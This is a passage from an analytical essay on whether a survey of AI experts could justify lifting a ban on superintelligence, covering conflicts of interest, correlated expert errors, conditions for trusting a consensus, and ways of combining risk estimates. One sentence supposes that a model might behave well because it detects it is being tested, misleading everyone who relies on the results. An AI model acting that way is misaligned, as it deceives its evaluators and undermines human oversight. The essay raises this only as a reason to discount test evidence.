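If payment cannot guarantee honesty, readers at least need to know which respondents have an interest in the answer. Many employees of AI companies own shares or share options whose value could depend on whether the ban ends. Even those who warn about the technology have a conflict of interest. SMARTmania reports that when marketing came up in Palisade Research's interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks.

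Other employees have publicly argued against their employers' apparent financial interest. The Los Angeles Times names two who in September 2026 endorsed the bill to ban superintelligence. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely result of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games.

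Their endorsements are not a sign that they would answer a survey dishonestly. A person who expects a catastrophe has good reason to support a ban, so a "no" from someone with Scholz's view would probably be sincere. Someone who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly might sincerely agree that it *can* be developed safely and still want to forbid it. The same applies to people with money at stake. A researcher who thinks superintelligence will be safe is more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, so she may own shares because of her belief.

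The motives behind chief executives' statements are harder to judge. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to SMARTmania. Slower development could cost both companies revenue, but rules that slow everyone down can also protect the leading companies from rivals.

Excluding everyone with an interest would not solve the problem, because who is excluded can determine the verdict. Suppose 400 of the 2,400 respondents own shares in AI companies, and 380 of them (95%) agree that superintelligence can be developed safely. Another 150 own no shares but have publicly endorsed a ban, and 30 of them (20%) agree.

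| Who is counted | Agree | Respondents | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,160 | 2,400 | 90% |
| Without shareholders | 1,780 | 2,000 | 89% |
| Without public supporters of a ban | 2,130 | 2,250 | 94.7% |
| Without either group | 1,750 | 1,850 | 94.6% |

A campaigner who wanted to keep the ban would exclude the shareholders, which would put agreement just below the threshold, while a company that wanted to end it would exclude the ban's supporters. The organisers should count everyone, publish all four rows and treat a result that depends on whether one group is counted as too close to settle the matter.

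Readers need to know respondents' interests, such as shareholdings, but disclosing them conflicts with anonymity. Anonymity protects a laboratory employee who may fear for her job if she says that her employer's plan is dangerous, and a safety researcher who may fear for her friendships and funding if she says that it is fine. It also protects anyone who lies. Publishing names would make it easier to embarrass dishonest respondents, but also to punish honest dissenters.

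An outside body could reduce the conflict by checking each person's employer, shareholdings and public positions, then publishing only group totals. It would have to merge small groups, because readers could work out who the respondents were from a result like "one of the three shareholders at a certain company disagreed". Respondents would also have to trust that body with information that could end their careers, and those with the most to hide might not answer.

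### Reasons, and a test of the stakes

Organisers could require everyone to name the step of the safety method that they find weakest and explain why it would or would not hold. Thoughtless expressive answers would then take more work, because respondents would have to defend them. The explanations would also reveal who is answering a different question. For example, "the companies will cut corners" is a reason to expect that superintelligence will be built unsafely, but not a reason to think the method fails.

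Requiring reasons does not detect lies very well, because a clever respondent can invent a plausible reason or have an AI system write one. But reasons give other researchers something to check, unlike a bare "no". If a shareholder or a campaigner points out a real flaw in a safety method, researchers can check the flaw whatever the respondent's motive. Reading all 2,400 explanations would be expensive, and reviewers may have loyalties of their own, so the organisers might have two reviewers from opposite sides examine a random sample of 200.

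Another option is the list experiment, which hides most individual answers even from the organisers. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus the statement about superintelligence. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.9, about 80% agree with the extra statement. This protects a frightened employee unless she agrees with all five statements or with none, because either count reveals her answer about superintelligence. The organisers can make those counts rare by choosing four harmless statements that few people would all accept or all reject. The method does not stop a strategic respondent from adding or subtracting one from her count. With 1,200 people in each half and a standard deviation of one statement, the margin of error is also about eight percentage points, too large to tell 85% agreement from 90%.

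The organisers could measure strategic answering by changing what depends on the answers. They would truthfully tell a random half of respondents that their answers will count towards the verdict, and the other half that theirs will go only to researchers, who will publish them after the government has decided. Suppose 90% of the first half and 82% of the second agree. With 1,200 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference is about three points, so chance would not explain the gap. Some respondents must have answered differently because the ban depended on their answers.

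A small gap would be some evidence against strategic answers but not against expressive ones, because people can show loyalty just as easily when their answers decide nothing. Some respondents might also doubt the promise to delay publication. Asking the same question every year, starting well before any ban depended on the answers, would help with both problems, because organisers would know how researchers answered when they had less reason to pretend. If agreement jumped from 60% to 90% in the year a ban began to depend on it, the change would need an explanation, such as a new safety method that had passed its tests.

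## How much evidence agreement adds

Suppose the researchers understood the question and answered honestly, those who didn't reply think like those who did, and 90% believe that superintelligence can be developed safely. The margin of error is about one percentage point, but that only describes how precisely the organisers measured opinion, and the opinion could still be wrong.

If 2,400 people each investigated the question independently and each had a 60% chance of being right, the majority would almost certainly be right. But researchers don't work independently, and a mistake they all share doesn't average out as their number grows.

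Scientists have made shared mistakes even about things they can measure. For more than two decades, the error ranges around the recommended value for the speed of light did not include today's best measurement. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has questioned experts on climate and energy for decades, gives this example in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*.

### What 2,400 experts are worth

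Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. That number is easy to derive in a simple case. Suppose each of n experts estimates the same quantity, their errors all have variance s², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The variance of their average is then s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ⁄ n. The average of k independent experts has variance s² ⁄ k, and the two are equal when

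k = n ⁄ (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Correlation between two experts' errors | 20 experts are worth | 2,400 experts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2,400 |
| 0.01 | 16.8 | 96 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

With a correlation (r) of 0.2, the respondents to the example survey provide about as much evidence as five independent experts, and the last 2,380 add less than one to that number. The number can't exceed 1 ⁄ r, however many people answer. The organisers would therefore learn more about what researchers think from a higher response rate, but hardly anything more about safety. A second group whose errors were unrelated to the first group's would help far more, doubling the number from five to ten.

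The figure of five is only a rough guide, because the formula applies to numerical estimates and the example survey asked a yes-or-no question. Nobody can measure r for superintelligence, because measuring errors requires knowing the right answer, and nobody does. The organisers could measure r on forecasts of alignment tests, but it might be higher for superintelligence, where no result has ever corrected mistakes that experts share.

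There are good reasons to expect AI experts' judgments to be substantially correlated. Researchers who publish at the same few venues read many of the same papers. They also rely on the same test results, since only a few companies train the most capable models and those companies decide what outsiders see. If a model behaved well because it detected that it was being tested, the results would mislead everyone who relied on them. Many of the people with direct knowledge work for those companies, where they share colleagues, internal documents and a financial interest. Safety researchers also share influences, including books and some funders, so their shared alarm needs a similar discount.

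Even perfect agreement can be misleading when experts share information. *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987) analyses a related problem. Suppose two researchers start at even odds that a safety method works. The method is four times as likely to pass a test if it works, and four times as likely to fail if it doesn't. Both researchers have read about the same passed test, and each has also run a private test that failed. Each researcher's two results cancel out, so both say 50%. But someone who knew all three results would count one pass and two failures, which gives odds of one to four, or a 20% chance that the method works. Survey organisers could discover this only by asking what evidence each answer rests on.

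### Conditions for trusting a consensus

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that another expert's agreement counts only if that expert reached the conclusion at least partly independently, so a thousand followers who repeat a guru's opinion add no evidence for it. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller finds this unsatisfactory because scientists who divide up the work and criticise one another often do better than people working alone, even though they depend on each other's results.

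Miller proposes that an outsider may infer a claim from scientists' consensus if the best explanation for their agreement is that they know something. The outsider first has to rule out luck, a deliberate show of unity, and evidence or biases that systematically mislead the whole group. Miller's example of a show of unity is a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on radiation, in which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses. They did so partly because they feared that physicists would claim the subject and partly because they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty.

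Miller argues that even a large and varied group can be biased, because many different biases sometimes favour the same conclusion. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, although the main cause was a bacterium. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from patients who took antacids for years than they would have from a single course of antibiotics.

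Biases can produce a broad majority much more easily than unanimity. Miller imagines 100 people who each have a 95% chance of believing a claim. The chance that all 100 believe it is about 0.6%, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%. Requiring 90% agreement therefore does little to guard against a bias that makes each person likely to believe the claim.

Miller's three conditions for treating a consensus as knowledge are:

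- The scientists share standards of evidence, formal methods and basic assumptions about what they are studying.
- Varied lines of evidence all appear to support the conclusion, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing contrary evidence.
- The people who agree are socially diverse, including in their employers and financial ties.

The third condition is separate from the second because interested parties can produce varied evidence. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by population studies and chemical analysis. If tobacco companies had paid for all of this research, their money would explain the agreement better than knowledge would. Diversity also guards against influences nobody has thought of, as random assignment does in a medical trial.

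All three conditions are matters of degree. A consensus that fails them may still be correct, but the agreement then adds no evidence beyond people's reasons for their views.

### AI safety against the three conditions

AI researchers don't share a standard for what would show that a superintelligence is safe, though they do share the mathematics of machine learning and many ways of measuring a model's performance. In the paired debates, for example, the two sides trusted different kinds of argument about the same risk.

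Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about the world, but they all use the same formalism, so Miller limits their consensus to the empirical content they share. By the same reasoning, AI researchers might have a real consensus that a model passed 198 of 200 safety tests but no consensus about what a more capable successor would do.

Researchers can test how models behave, examine their internal workings, study past incidents and construct theoretical arguments. The first three all concern systems weaker than a superintelligence, so they are evidence about its safety only if the results carry over. If the results don't carry over, all three are unreliable guides to its safety, however well they agree. Theory might provide more independent evidence, although a proof would still depend on how well its assumptions described the real system. Companies also keep some test results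 private, so outsiders can't rule out suppressed evidence.

The third condition is the easiest to check, and a survey helps with it most. The AI experts in Pew Research Center's survey were mostly men, and most of the MIT panel members whose region is known were from North America or Europe. Financial ties probably matter more here than gender or region. A finding that superintelligence is safe would be much more convincing if university researchers, government scientists and longtime safety critics accepted it than if it came mostly from people with shares in AI companies.

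Agreement among 90% of experts today would therefore be weak evidence that superintelligence is safe. It would be much stronger evidence if researchers first agreed on what counts as success, and teams with different funders and research methods then tested the same safety technique on successive generations of models.

Miller accepts the sociologist Steve Fuller's view that an accidental consensus, in which each person reaches the same belief for their own reasons, can't indicate knowledge. Fuller's standard example is a random group of people answering a pollster. For Miller, a consensus is a position that scientists jointly adopt and reason from, so a survey of private opinions can miss it, even when many respondents agree.

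### Is there a better guide?

One objection is that lay people and governments have to rely on somebody. A minister can't check whether a safety method works, and she can't easily check Miller's conditions either, because it takes expertise to see that two lines of evidence depend on the same assumption. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* observes that decision makers routinely consult experts when the evidence is mixed or insufficient. If the minister discounts the 90%, she will probably rely on her own instincts, a company's assurances or the most persuasive dissenter she has met, all of which are worse guides than even five independent experts.

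This is a strong argument about what she should believe. A patient in 1970 who trusted her doctor about ulcers was wrong, but she had no good way of knowing that the few who suspected bacteria were right. The argument is weaker as a reason to end a ban, because the best guide available may still be poor. Morgan warns that people can know a great deal about a subject and still have little or no basis for predicting it, especially when the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. The outcome of building superintelligence depends on that behaviour and on an untested technology.

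Morgan also says that eliciting judgments is no substitute for research, and is most useful when a decision can't wait for it. A government with a working ban may be able to wait, but if it has good reason to think another country is about to build superintelligence anyway, it may have to act on whatever experts say now.

### Five estimates and three totals

A government that relies on experts still has to decide how to use their different estimates. Suppose five experts put the risk of catastrophe from a safety method at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 20% and 50%. The organisers could combine these estimates in at least three ways.

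| Method | How it works | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Take the middle answer | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the five odds, take the fifth root and convert back to a probability | 2.6% |
| Mean | Add the five answers and divide by five | 14.3% |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 ⁄ 0.8, or 0.25. The product of the five odds is about 0.0000000127, and its fifth root is 0.026, or roughly 1 to 38.

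The mean is more than 14 times the median. A 5% limit would forbid development only if we use the mean, and a 2% limit would also forbid it if we use the geometric mean.

The mean suits someone who thinks any of the experts could be right, and the median limits the influence of extreme answers. The geometric mean of odds reflects the difference between small estimates such as 0.1% and 1%, which hardly affects the mean.

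The geometric mean also comes out the same whether the organisers combine the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a test result is twice as likely if the method leads to catastrophe as if it doesn't, so every expert doubles their odds. The geometric mean becomes 5.0% in either order. The mean becomes 25% if the organisers combine the estimates first and 21% if the experts update first.

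The geometric mean's weakness is that tiny estimates can change it a lot. If the expert who answered 0.1% had answered one in a million, the geometric mean would have fallen from 2.6% to 0.7%, while the arithmetic mean would have stayed at 14.3%. A single answer of 0% would make the geometric mean zero, even if the other four experts said 50%. Seven participants in the persuasion tournament answered exactly zero, so organisers would need to decide how to handle such answers before seeing any.

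None of these methods corrects for shared evidence. For the two researchers who had each seen a failed test, all three methods give 50%, but the evidence supports 20%.

### Low numbers and "probably safe"

A combined risk of 2.6% does not show that the five experts agree, because none of them gave an answer close to it. Three think the risk is at most 1% and two think it is at least 20%. They may well differ because they have incompatible ideas of how the system would behave.

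Experts can also describe a risk in the same words while disagreeing about how probable it is. Morgan reports an exercise in which members of a science advisory committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency assigned probabilities to phrases such as "likely" and "not likely". The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude, and the highest they would call "not likely" varied by more than five. Two members might therefore both call a catastrophe "not likely" when one means a probability of up to one in ten and the other means up to one in a million.

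Experts can agree on the size of a risk that many people would refuse to take. Suppose all 2,400 respondents put the risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 4%. They could all truthfully say that superintelligence is probably safe. Someone could accept their estimate and still object to a one in 25 chance of hundreds of millions of deaths. AI researchers are better placed than most people to estimate the risk, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it everyone else should bear.

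### Reporting judgments side by side

Morgan thinks it is generally better not to combine experts' judgments. In slides from 2014, he advises organisers to show the range of judgments, because a combined distribution may represent nobody's view when experts use very different models of the science. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, published the same year, he treats elicitation as a valuable addition to other evidence in making policy.

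He is firmest about estimates that feed into a non-linear calculation. Suppose one expert puts the risk from each superintelligent system at 0.1% and another puts it at 20%, and companies will build ten systems whose failures are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1% on the first estimate and 89% on the second, which average to 45%. If the organisers average the two estimates first, they get 10.05% per system and a 65% chance of at least one catastrophe.

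Morgan advises choosing experts to cover all the major perspectives in a field, without trying to represent them in proportion as a poll would. If three of five experts chosen this way called a method safe, that would not mean that 60% of the field agreed. His approach would show a government what the dispute is about, but not how widespread each view is.

David Keith, who has worked with Morgan on climate elicitation, goes further in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996). He says that when opinions are hard to combine, this should be a "warning flag" to look for another kind of policy analysis rather than a better formula. In his view, too much climate analysis seemed designed for a benevolent world dictator who needed one set of numbers for a cost-benefit calculation.

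The government could instead analyse the decision separately under each expert's view. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, suggests this approach when judgments differ widely. With a 5% limit, three of the five experts' estimates would allow development and two would forbid it. The government would then know that its choice depends on which group is right, and could fund research on the point they disagree on. Reporting the views separately also preserves minority objections. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which covers two flame retardants, notes that experts' opinions are often more diverse than consensus documents suggest.

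The case for combining experts' estimates is that a government must eventually make one decision, such as whether to lift a ban. If the organisers publish five estimates without combining them, each minister will do so privately, perhaps by trusting the expert whose answer is most convenient. A formula chosen in advance can at least be inspected. Combined forecasts are also often more accurate than a typical individual's, as they were in the persuasion tournament, although shared errors limit that advantage.

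For a decision about risk, organisers should probably publish every expert's estimate alongside a combined figure, calculated with a formula they fixed beforehand. The consensus condition requires only the individual estimates, because a combined figure can't show whether experts agree. If the organisers had published only the combined figure of 2.6%, a government with a 5% limit could have ended the ban without learning that two of its five experts put the risk at 20% and 50%.
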